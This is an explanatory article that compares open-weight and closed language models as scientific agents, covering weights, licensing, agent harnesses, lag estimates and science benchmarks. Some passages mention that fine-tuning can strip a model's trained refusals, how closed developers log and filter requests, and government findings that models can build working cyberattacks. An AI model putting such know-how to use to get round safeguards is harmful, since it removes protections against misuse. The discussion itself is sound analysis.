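# Open-Weight and Closed AI Models as Scientific Agents: Capability, Access and Safety

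## What are open-weight models, closed models and scientific agents?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone may download, run and alter. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights private, so other people can use the model only through an app or a paid interface. Either kind can form the core of a scientific agent, a language model that carries out research tasks by working in a loop with tools such as code, databases, simulators or laboratory instruments. The models discussed here are mostly large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

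### Weights and what their holder can do

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Software cuts a text into short pieces, called tokens, and turns them into numbers. From those numbers, the function calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the function again. The weights are the adjustable numbers inside the function. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts them to improve the predictions, and afterwards they stay fixed. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, describes weights as the values learned in training that let a model's architecture turn an input into an output. The architecture specifies which multiplications and additions the function performs, and in what order. Anyone with the architecture, the weights and a program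 to run them has the whole working model.

The weights are a set of files. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which about 104 billion are active at a time, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). At half a byte per parameter, the weights would fill roughly 1.4 terabytes. In November 2026 Moonshot put the files on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Copying them takes only time and enough disk space, but running them takes hardware that few individuals own.

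A person who holds the files can run the model privately. When Amazon (2026) announced its own open-weight model, Ergo, it said customers wanted control over their AI, either to run a model on their own hardware or to customise it with their own data. A hospital laboratory that runs a model on its own hardware can keep patient records in the building. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* lists data privacy and the ability to audit and modify a model among the reasons for adoption.

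The holder can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new data to change what it does. A laboratory might train the model on a few thousand of its own protocols and corrected analyses, which would change the weights slightly and produce a new set that the laboratory controls. Fine-tuning works just as well for other purposes, including removing a model's trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

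Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep it permanently. A scientist can rerun an analysis on exactly the same weights five years later, which matters when a published result depends on them. Permanence also means that a developer who finds a serious flaw a week after release can publish a corrected version but cannot delete the copies people already have.

### What the developer of a closed model keeps

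A closed model runs on computers that its developer operates or rents. Programs usually send it requests through an API (application programming interface), and the developer charges by the token. Because all requests and answers pass through the developer's service, the developer can monitor use by logging requests and looking for patterns across an account, and can close the account.

The developer can also filter requests with a separate program, which may block a request before the model receives it or send it to a different model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that its benchmark scores for two closed models, Claude Fable 5 and Sol, are for deployed systems with fallbacks. A customer of such a service buys the behaviour of a whole system that includes the weights as one component.

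The developer of a closed model also sets its price and decides how long it stays available. The developer can change the model without changing its name, or retire it, and a researcher who built a method on the old version has no copy to go back to. Developers of open-weight models can raise prices too. Mozilla records that the Chinese developer DeepSeek raised its list price for output by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 in August 2026. But users of an open-weight model can respond to such a rise by moving to another company that hosts the same weights, or by hosting the weights themselves.

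The same model can be closed at first and open-weight later. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported that Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 through its own apps and API, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and promised to release the weights on 4 November. For those twelve days it was, in effect, a closed model. Moonshot had a practical reason to release weights. Three days after it unveiled the earlier Kimi K3 in July, it stopped taking new subscriptions because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. A few days before K3's weights were due, Krywko (2026) argued in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that releasing them could spread the model well beyond the machines Moonshot could supply.

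A developer can still change what a model learns before releasing its weights. Moonshot said it cut hacking data before releasing K3.1 Pro, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). K3.1 Pro still scored 64% on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index of cybersecurity skill, against 41% for Kimi K3, according to Franzen. After release, the only developer measures that stay with the model are those built into it, and anyone who holds the weights can alter them.

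### Open-weight and open-source

People often use "open-source" for any model they can download. The Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Definition sets a higher bar. Users must be free to use the system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it, and to make those freedoms real the developer must provide three things:

- the parameters, including the weights;
- the complete source code used to train and run the system;
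- "data information", detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The last of these is where most releases fall short. A developer need not publish every training document, since privacy or copyright law may forbid it. It must, however, describe all the data, including any it cannot share: where they came from, how it selected, labelled and filtered them, and where others can get the parts that are obtainable. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none came with the data recipe the definition asks for. (Mozilla's page sets out ten criteria beside this finding, but they belong to the Initiative's older definition for software. The data requirement is in the AI definition.)

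Some models are fully open. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, points to a Swiss public consortium that trained a model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code. Slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025), which promotes the management of open-source software in organisations, list OLMo and Pythia among examples of open-source AI and place Llama and Mixtral, two widely known downloadable model families, outside the definition.

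Licences separate the categories further. Ergo comes under Amazon's own licence, which *Amazon Ergo* (2026), an article on the German AI news site KIberblick, describes as more generous than its name suggests but not open source. The Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025* reports that custom licences are increasingly popular and that many restrict use. About half of the models in the count it cites had no licence, which leaves users to guess what they may do.

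A scientist who has only a model's weights can rerun, probe and retrain it, but cannot properly check whether the questions on a scientific test were already in the training data, or trace an odd bias to its origin. Disclosure of the training data matters much less for misuse, because running or fine-tuning a model requires the weights but not the original data.

### Who makes the leading models

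In December 2026 the best publicly available closed model was Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, and the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). It compares models on a common scale from Artificial Analysis and puts the open-weight leader about three months behind. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, led the American open-weight models. OpenAI's GPT-6 series and Google's Gemini models are also closed. Other current open-weight models include GLM 5.3 from China and Mistral Large 4 from France.

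Most of the widely used open-weight models come from Chinese companies. By Mozilla's count, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many different models, were open-weight, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. In a 2026 survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, half of developers used both open and closed models.

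### How a scientific agent works

A language model on its own only produces text. To analyse data or operate an instrument it needs a harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions and runs the loop. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on agents, write the complete system as

S = (M, H, E, U),

where M is the model, H the harness, E the environment in which actions take effect, and U the user or institution that sets the goal and grants the authority to pursue it.

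Suppose a biologist has grown six yeast cultures at each of two temperatures and measured how active every gene was. The result is a gene-expression table with about 6,000 rows, one per gene, and twelve columns, one per culture. Each entry is the number of RNA fragments that a sequencing machine read from that gene in that culture. A second file records the temperature of each culture. The biologist asks the agent to find the genes whose activity changes with temperature and to write a short report.

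The harness first assembles a text and sends it to the model. The text contains standing instructions, the biologist's request, the names of the two files and a description of the one available tool, which runs Python code.

The model replies with a plan to inspect the files, adjust for differences in how deeply the machine read each culture, test each gene for a difference, correct for the number of tests, and report the results. Without the correction for the number of tests, about 300 of the 6,000 genes would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, even if temperature had no effect.

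Along with the plan, the model writes a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and supplies its arguments. Here it names the Python tool and supplies a few lines of code to open the files. The harness, rather than the model, executes the call. It checks that the call is allowed, runs the code in a sandbox (a workspace sealed off from the rest of the computer) and appends the output to the conversation. Then it sends the whole conversation back to the model, which has no other record of what has happened so far.

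The model's next tool call contains code to join the two files and run the tests. Python stops with an error because no culture names match, and the harness passes the error message back to the model. The earlier output shows that the table has "heat_1" where the second file has "Heat-1", so the model writes a third call, which converts the names to one spelling, confirms that all twelve match, and repeats the analysis. This time the harness returns a list of genes. The model then writes the report, including a note on the mismatch. Because this reply contains no tool call, the harness saves the report with the code and ends the loop.

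The model made the plan, wrote the code, diagnosed the error and worded the report. The harness supplied the tools, permissions, memory and stopping rule, and only the harness accessed the files directly. A more elaborate harness might also cap spending, require the biologist's approval for certain steps, or store the passwords for a database.

Mistakes that trigger an error message are easy to notice. If the model had matched cultures to temperatures by their position in the file, the code might have run without errors but compared the wrong groups. Zhu and Cai note more generally that a tool call can be valid in form but wrong in meaning, and that one success is weak evidence of consistency. If an agent succeeds with probability p on each run and its errors are independent, it succeeds k times in a row with probability p^k. An agent that succeeds on 90% of runs would succeed ten times in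 a row only about 35% of the time.

The division of labour also affects how to read test scores. Zhu and Cai cite SWE-agent, a system for repairing software, as direct evidence that the design of the commands and feedback changes what a model can accomplish. In published results on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 63.3% in Amazon's testing, 65.7% in Moonshot's and 67% in Artificial Analysis's. Chance may explain part of the spread, as may the different harnesses and test conditions.

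Coscientist, a 2023 system, is an early example of a scientific agent. It connected OpenAI's closed model GPT-4 to literature search, code execution and laboratory automation, and used these tools to optimise palladium-catalysed chemical reactions.

The yeast analysis took four requests to the model. If the model is closed, all four pass through its developer's service, each including the conversation so far, and the developer can record or refuse any of them. If a hosting company runs an open-weight model for the biologist, that company receives the requests instead. It can also record or refuse them, and it decides whether to check them. If the weights are on the laboratory's own server, no outside party receives the requests, and whoever runs the harness decides which limits to keep. These differences raise the questions of who can use capable scientific agents and what protects against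 harm when the developer no longer receives the requests.

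## How many months behind the closed frontier are open-weight models?

Estimates made in 2026 range from about two to about ten months. Much of the spread comes from the choice of tests and the date of measurement, so the figures mean little without their methods.

### How to compute a lag

The lag at a given score is the time from when a closed model first reached it to when an open-weight model first did. OpenAI released o1-preview, an early "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before answering, on 12 September 2024. It crossed several score thresholds on various benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks). DeepSeek released the weights of R1, which crossed several of the same thresholds, 130 days later, on 20 January 2025. Each threshold that both models crossed therefore counts as one measurement of a lag of about 4.3 months.

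An analyst can divide a benchmark's score range into steps of, for example, five percentage points and record the lag at each step. If closed models have passed a step and open-weight models have not, the time elapsed so far is only a minimum for the lag. Measured lags therefore show how long open-weight developers took to match older closed models, but nobody can yet know how long they will take to match the newest one.

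A single benchmark can rarely track progress for long, because most saturate within months or years. The best models then all score near the top, and the test no longer separates them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) presents a statistical method that combines many benchmarks by putting model ability and test difficulty on one numerical scale.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models, does something similar with item response theory, a technique from educational testing. CAISI (2026) gives each model i an ability θᵢ and each question j a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the model answers correctly with probability

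p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Software then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the record of right and wrong answers. CAISI reports ability on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. In its evaluation of May 2026, the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and the closed GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's odds are therefore about 14 times as high, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. To turn scores into a lag, the analyst finds the day a closed model first reached the open-weight model's score.

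### Release day and today

The lag on release day never changes afterwards. The lag today grows by one day every day until a better open-weight model appears.

Raschka's December 2026 figures show the difference. They use a scale that Artificial Analysis builds with item response theory. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September. Moonshot released Kimi's weights 64 days later, on 4 November. No open-weight model had scored higher by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo scored 323, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached in June, so it was 175 days behind when it was released and 177 days behind on 3 December. The closed leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

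The lag depends on which date counts as the release. It was 52 days if K3.1 Pro's release is dated to when Moonshot began selling access, rather than when it published the weights.

The lag averaged over time is normally longer than the lag on release days. If a new open-weight leader arrives every 100 days, always 64 days behind the closed frontier, the lag climbs from 64 days to 164 before each new release and averages 114. Two people could therefore publish figures for the same releases that differ by almost a factor of two.

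### Estimates for general capability

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average gap was 8 index points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

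"Not significantly better" is a generous standard. Epoch recalculated the index on many random resamples of the benchmark scores and counted an open-weight model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them. When Epoch required a strictly higher score instead, the same data showed a lag of six months.

Mozilla estimated the lag from the length of the tasks that models can complete. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures how long each task takes a skilled person and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data and found that the leading closed models handled tasks 1.74 times as long as the leading open-weight models did. Task length for closed models doubled every 5.5 months. A factor of 1.74 is log₂(1.74) ≈ 0.8 doublings, so the lag is 0.8 × 5.5 ≈ 4.4 months.

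The lag in months also depends on how fast closed models improve. If they doubled their task length every three months, the same ratio of 1.74 would mean a lag of only 2.4 months, even though open-weight models would be just as far behind in capability.

In 2026, other analysts applied the threshold method to 17 benchmarks, nine with public questions and eight with private ones, and collected about 110 crossings. They found open-weight models roughly four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones.

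CAISI's results are consistent with this. It judged DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, to be about as capable as GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked level with closed models only two months old. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, released GLM-5.2 in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts it level with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a shorter lag of about six months. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, both much newer than GPT-5.2.

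### Estimates for cyber capability

Governments test models' hacking skills closely, so separate lag estimates exist for hacking. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open-weight and closed models on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher, with five attempts at each. AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one released five months before it.

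AISI also tested the models on simulated attacks against company networks. One attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. On average over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. V4 Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading cyber model even when it was new.

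Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, took the larger gap on long attacks as a sign that open-weight models sometimes generalise less well than closed ones. That may be right, but AISI was more cautious because it had fewer networks than short tasks and could not tell whether a stalled model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had lost track of a long plan.

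In a later preliminary assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found Kimi K3 significantly below the latest closed models. In October, Barry placed Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier on Epoch's cyber index (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 could build complete, working attacks on its own, five months after Anthropic first announced that ability in its restricted model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, and the comparison concerns a single threshold, which two models can both pass and still differ widely in ability. CAISI had found a large gap when it tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, which earned 21% of the available credit on a benchmark that scores how powerful an attack a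 model can build, compared with 57% for Mythos Preview.

| Source | Date | Basis of comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, tests in five fields | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Capabilities index, daily average | 4 months (6 on the strict rule) |
| Analysis of 17 benchmarks | 2026 | Score thresholds | 4–6 months public, 8–10 private |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general capability | about 6 months |
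| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber tasks and simulated networks | 4–7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | about 4.4 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber index | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, progress index | 64 days at release, 93 on 3 December |

### Why the estimates differ

Several groups have estimated how far DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the closed frontier. An online chart, *How far behind is open-source AI?*, puts it 2.2 months behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. AISI estimated five months using short cyber tasks, and CAISI estimated eight using a broad suite of tests. The model's weights were the same each time, so most of the difference between the estimates must come from the tests and how people ran them.

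One likely cause is training towards public tests. Published questions can end up in a model's training data, and a developer can keep adjusting a model until its score on a well-known benchmark rises. In CAISI's results, V4 Pro was within a point or so of Claude Opus 4.6 on public science questions and a public mathematics contest. But V4 Pro scored 44% to Opus 4.6's 60% on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, and 46% to 63% on a semi-private test of abstract puzzles. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it did not pick them for their results.

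Secrecy is probably not the whole explanation. The public mathematics tests were nearly saturated, so good models all scored about the same. V4 Pro also trailed Opus 4.6 by 32% to 46% on a difficult set of hacking challenges that CAISI has made public. Hard tasks with many steps seem to separate the models even when the questions are public. The private benchmarks are also not completely private. OpenAI had access to part of one mathematics benchmark, and closed models receive some puzzle questions through their developers' own services. Any advantage from this would favor the closed models and make the lag on private tests look longer than it is.

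Faulty hosting can also lower an open-weight model's score on private tests. Testers want to keep the questions away from developers, so they often send them to an outside company that hosts the model and promises to keep no records. That company may serve the model with a subtle fault. CAISI avoided this risk by running V4 Pro on cloud machines it controlled. It checked the set-up by reproducing DeepSeek's published score on one benchmark, and still measured a lag of eight months. Bad hosting therefore cannot explain the whole gap on private tests.

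Smaller details of a test matter too. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends. In the same assessment, CAISI measured the closed models' capabilities with their outer safeguards switched off, so the versions it compared with GLM-5.2 may do more than the public ones.

Missing test results can distort the estimated lag. If nobody tested the first open-weight model capable of passing a threshold, a later model gets the credit and the lag looks too long, while a missing closed model makes it look too short. The analysis of 17 benchmarks excluded thresholds where an untested model would probably have changed the result. Claude Opus 4.7 made the initial judgements, and the analysts overruled it where they thought it was too strict.

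Testers also tend to run more closed models than open-weight ones. Luck affects every score, so the first model to reach a given score is more likely than most to have been lucky. Because more closed models are tested, one of them is more likely to reach that score early by luck, which makes the lag look longer.

All the general estimates leave out unreleased models. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and Epoch warns that its four-month estimate may be too short for this reason. The omission makes no difference to a scientist choosing between models today, but it matters more to someone who wants to know how soon the strongest existing abilities will become downloadable.

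Of these effects, only the difference between public and private tests has a rough estimate, about four months in the 17-benchmark analysis. Hosting faults and the larger number of closed entries shift the measured gap in the opposite direction from training towards public tests, so adding a standard correction to every estimate would be a mistake.

### Is the gap narrowing?

On some measures, the evidence that the gap is narrowing looks strong. *How far behind is open-source AI?* shows the lag peaking at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, then falling to between 2 and 3.5 months. AISI puts the lag in cyber capabilities at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released from January to September 2025. Mozilla found that the length of tasks open-weight models can complete was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both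 rates held, open-weight models would close the remaining gap of 0.8 doublings in about eleven months.

Other series show the lag growing. On the 17 benchmarks, it was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since, on both public and private tests. Epoch AI estimated an average lag of three months in October 2025 and later put it at four, but the rise is weak evidence because the first average covers almost three years and the second covers five months. *Latest open artifacts (#21)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) described CAISI's May results as showing a gap that widens over time.

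Part of this conflict comes from where each trend starts. DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1 25 days later. V3 matched a closed model almost ten months old, while R1 matched one a little over four months old. Starting a trend at V3 therefore catches open-weight models at an unusually bad moment, and starting at R1 catches them at an unusually good one. Raschka's figures for the lag at release have no obvious trend: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in July 2024, then 130 for R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro, with Ergo at 175.

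Extending a straight line to forecast the lag can be badly wrong, as a prediction from June 2026 shows. Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, fitted a line to the lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index since the summer of 2024 and projected that it would reach zero on the date in the title. On that day, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on a related index from the same firm.

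Dborin had not believed the line either, and he repeated the calculation on all 18 benchmarks and indexes for which Artificial Analysis supplied data. The average lag barely changed over the whole period, staying at just under five months. Much of the apparent progress came from coding, where the lag had fallen from 15 months to one or two. On most of the other measures, it had risen moderately.

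*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues for examining the gap separately in three eras of language models (early scaling, reasoning and agentic) rather than looking for a single long trend. It uses different benchmarks for each era. At the start of an era, a closed laboratory makes an advance and pulls ahead, then others work out what it did, copy it and close the gap. On the paper's composite scores, the time open-weight models took to match an era's first closed model halved from each era to the next.

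The cycle fits what the other series show, including the good month for open-weight models when R1 copied the reasoning advance. The halving is less reliable because three eras give only two comparisons, and both depend on where each era is taken to begin. Catch-up times also measure how long open-weight models take to match the first closed model of an era. The leading closed model has usually improved by then, so catch-up times could keep falling while the lag behind the newest model stayed the same.

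The data support a large narrowing of the lag in coding, at least on the benchmarks Dborin used, and a moderate one in AISI's cyber tests up to mid-2026, but they do not establish a general narrowing. AISI cautioned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Barry's later figure of six to seven months comes from different tests, so it cannot show whether the cyber lag has widened again.

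The lag can also differ widely between fields at the same time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months in September 2026 on Epoch's test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Earlier that month, Mozilla reported that Kimi K3 scored within half a point of a leading closed model on a test of command-line work. A laboratory choosing a scientific agent therefore needs scores on scientific tasks, because a general index could overstate or understate the lag on those tasks.

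## How do open-weight and closed models compare on scientific agent tasks?

The gap depends on the kind of research. Closed models lead by a wide margin on long workflows in which every part must be right. Open-weight models come much closer on data analysis tasks that give partial credit, and probably on summaries of medical evidence. Few tests of open-ended research include an open-weight model, and even closed models do poorly on that work.

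A year earlier, open-weight models were far behind on science overall. *AstaBench* (2025), from the non-profit institute Ai2, covers literature work, coding, data analysis and complete research projects in more than 2,400 problems. In August 2025, the best agent built on an open-weight model used Llama 4 Scout and scored 12.4%. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 43.3% in a simple loop of reasoning and tool calls, and Ai2's own specialised agent, which used five closed models, scored 53.0%. The open-weight models a laboratory would consider today all came out later.

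Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 eight days later. The two models are especially easy to compare because they are nearly the same age and testers have since run both on several of the same benchmarks.

### Long research workflows

Terminal-Bench-Science tests whether an agent can complete a workflow taken from a scientist's own research. The team behind Terminal-Bench, led from Stanford University, released version 0.1 in August 2026. An agent receives instructions and data in a sealed workspace with a command line, and must produce files such as an analysis, a simulation or a proof. Test programs specific to each task check these files. In one task, the agent must use satellite images and an expert's written protocol to classify how each of 40 lakes on the Greenland ice sheet drained over a melt season. Another requires a proof in Lean, a language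 in which a computer checks every step.

Researchers proposed 920 tasks for Terminal-Bench. Reviewers approved 464 of the proposals, contributors submitted 386 finished tasks, and the release included 70: 19 from the life sciences, 17 from the physical sciences, 17 from the mathematical sciences, nine from engineering and eight from the Earth sciences. The call for tasks excluded hypothesis generation and literature review because each task had to produce outputs that a program could check.

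The table combines the August results with newer models' results on the same 70 tasks, from Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science* leaderboard. Snorkel AI, a data company, helps fund the benchmark. Each model attempted each task three times, for a total of 210 runs per model.

| Model | Weights | Released (2026) | Harness | Runs solved | Successes out of 210 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 3 September | Codex | 68.1% | 143 |
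| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 22 September | Claude Code | 63.3% | 133 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Closed | 1 September | Claude Code | 40.0% | 84 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 24 July | Claude Code | 30.0% | 63 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 9 July | Codex | 22.4% | 47 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 9 June | Claude Code | 21.4% | 45 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Probably open | 10 September | Codex | 15.7% | 33 |
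| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 28 May | Claude Code | 10.5% | 22 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Closed | 9 July | Codex | 8.6% | 18 |
| GLM 5.3 | Open | 14 August | Claude Code | 8.1% | 17 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 16 July | Claude Code | 7.1% | 15 |

In August, the best closed model solved almost four times as many runs as the best open-weight model. The two open-weight models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, differed by two runs out of 210, and GLM 5.3 was five runs behind Claude Opus 4.8. Both gaps are too small to show which model is better.

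Opus 5's 22.9-point lead over Kimi K3 is very unlikely to be due to chance. The standard error of a success rate p over n independent runs is √(p(1−p)/n). This gives the margins Snorkel AI reports, which are 3.2 percentage points for Opus 5 and 1.8 for Kimi K3. They are slightly too small, because a model that fails a task once will often fail it again for the same reason. If the three attempts at each task count as one independent result, n falls to 70 and the errors rise to 5.5 and 3.1 points. Even then, the lead is about 3.6 times its standard error.

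It is less certain how far the result applies to ordinary laboratory work, because the team picked tasks that the leading closed models could not reliably solve. The team aimed for those models to complete only 10–20% of tasks at release, and calibrated version 0.1 against Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. This filter lowers Opus 5's score in particular, because it removes tasks that Opus 5 solves easily, even if every open-weight model fails them. But it also removes tasks that both kinds of model solve easily.

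Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, a closed and an open-weight model can both solve 60, only the closed model can solve another 20, and neither can reliably solve the last 20. On the full set, the closed model would score at least 80% and the open-weight model at least 60%. Once reviewers remove the tasks the closed model solves easily, only the hardest 20 remain, and scores on those are a poor guide to performance on the other 80. Both models should succeed more often on a laboratory's more routine jobs, probably with a smaller ratio between their success rates.

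Closed models raised the top score on this test from 30.0% (Opus 5) in late July to 68.1% (GPT-6 Astra) less than six weeks later. The best score from a developer of open-weight models was 15.7%, by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash; DeepSeek's V4 Pro solved 3.8%. Snorkel AI does not mark which models are open-weight, but DeepSeek published the weights of its earlier models.

V4.1 Flash, which scored 15.7%, came out only 93 days after Claude Fable 5, the first closed model on the leaderboard to pass that score. But the best closed score more than tripled in that time, and by then the best closed agent usually succeeded, while V4.1 Flash usually failed.

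The gap also varies by field. In the physical sciences, V4.1 Flash and Opus 5 each solved 14 of 51 runs, while GPT-6 Astra solved 30. In the mathematical sciences, V4.1 Flash solved six of 51 and GPT-6 Astra solved 41. With so few runs, each rate has a standard error of four to seven percentage points.

V4.1 Flash cost $386 to run on the whole evaluation, compared with $4,874 for Opus 5.5, and about a third as much per success. This saves money only if the scientist can tell a success from a failure without redoing the work, which is possible with a Lean proof but much harder with a classification of lakes.

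The 70 tasks were public by the time the September models came out, and some of those models may have been trained on them or on similar ones. New tasks would show how much this affected their scores. The team set a 5 October deadline for contributions to version 0.2, but in late November Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* page still listed the same three leaders on the science benchmark, with unchanged scores. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new open-weight leader, was not among them, so it had either scored below 40.0% or not yet been tested. The same page ranked it third on Terminal-Bench 4.0, with 60.9% compared with 64.8% for Opus 5.5.

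### Data analysis with partial credit

Kimi K3 comes much closer to Opus 5 when agents earn points for each part of an analysis. *SciWorkBench* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 combinations of model and harness on 98 tasks from biology, chemistry, materials science and physics, chosen from 647 candidates. The tasks use data from published papers or from experts' own projects, and the agents worked without internet access.

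One task concerns ruthenium oxide catalysts, some of which last far longer than others in acid. The agent receives 26 worksheets of measurements along with other data, and has to decide which of five explanations best fits the data. It must deliver seven files, including a report, a figure and a table of the evidence for and against each explanation. Of the 100 points available, checking the data earns up to 20 and calculating the right quantities up to 30. Comparing the explanations and choosing one earns up to 25, so an agent can pick the wrong explanation and still earn a respectable score.

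GPT-5.6 Sol came first with an average of 57.38 points, just ahead of Opus 5 at 57.31. Kimi K3 scored 47.42, or 83% of Opus 5's score. On Terminal-Bench-Science, it solved only 24% as many runs as Opus 5. It trailed least in biology, at 45.7 to 51.5, and most in chemistry and materials science, at 51.7 to 67.6. Kimi K3 beat the older Opus 4.8 in biology, roughly matched it in physics and trailed it in chemistry and materials.

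Several details of the set-up could have shifted these scores by a few points. The graders were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex, the same combination that came first. Zhang and colleagues removed the models' names from the work, but a model may still prefer answers that resemble its own. They ran Kimi K3 at its maximum thinking setting and Opus 5 at "high", which may have helped Kimi K3. Most of the researchers work at Alibaba, whose model Qwen3.8-Max came third with 49.43. They have not released the full data or the grading code, so nobody else can yet repeat the test.

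All the models, both open-weight and closed, made similar mistakes. Agents often knew the relevant science but applied a procedure that did not suit the data. They also tended to check whether the code ran and the files existed, rather than whether the result made scientific sense, so they continued with the wrong approach. Matching the yeast cultures to the wrong temperatures would be one such mistake.

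### How much the harness matters

Both benchmarks ran open-weight models in Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, coding harnesses that the two companies built for their own closed models. Developers train their models to use the tools in their own harness, so an open-weight model might do worse in either.

Zhang and colleagues ran four models in both harnesses on SciWorkBench, which gives some idea of how much the harness affects scores. Kimi K3 scored 47.42 in Claude Code and 40.82 in Codex. GLM-5.3-Flash, from the same family as GLM 5.3, dropped from 46.97 in Claude Code to 32.85 in Codex, while Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 22.12 to 37.59. Claude Code therefore looks like a reasonable choice for Kimi K3 and GLM, although a harness designed for them might work better still. DeepSeek's models ran in Codex on Terminal-Bench-Science, so that leaderboard understates their ability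 if Codex lowers their scores as it did GLM-5.3-Flash's.

A shared harness built by neither developer allows a more even comparison. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in its own harness. Each agent plays an applied scientist in a company and must build another AI agent, for example one that checks invoices or answers bank customers. The benchmark does not cover natural science, but some of the work resembles research, since the agent must find out what the user needs, design its own tests and use them to improve the system.

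Scoring rewards reliability, because each model builds every system three times and only the worst result counts for each test case. One failed build reduces the score for the whole task to zero. Opus 5 scored 55.7%, Opus 4.8 39.9% and Kimi K3 31.3%. GPT-5.5, a closed model, scored 11.9%. OpenAI's older open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small closed model, both scored zero.

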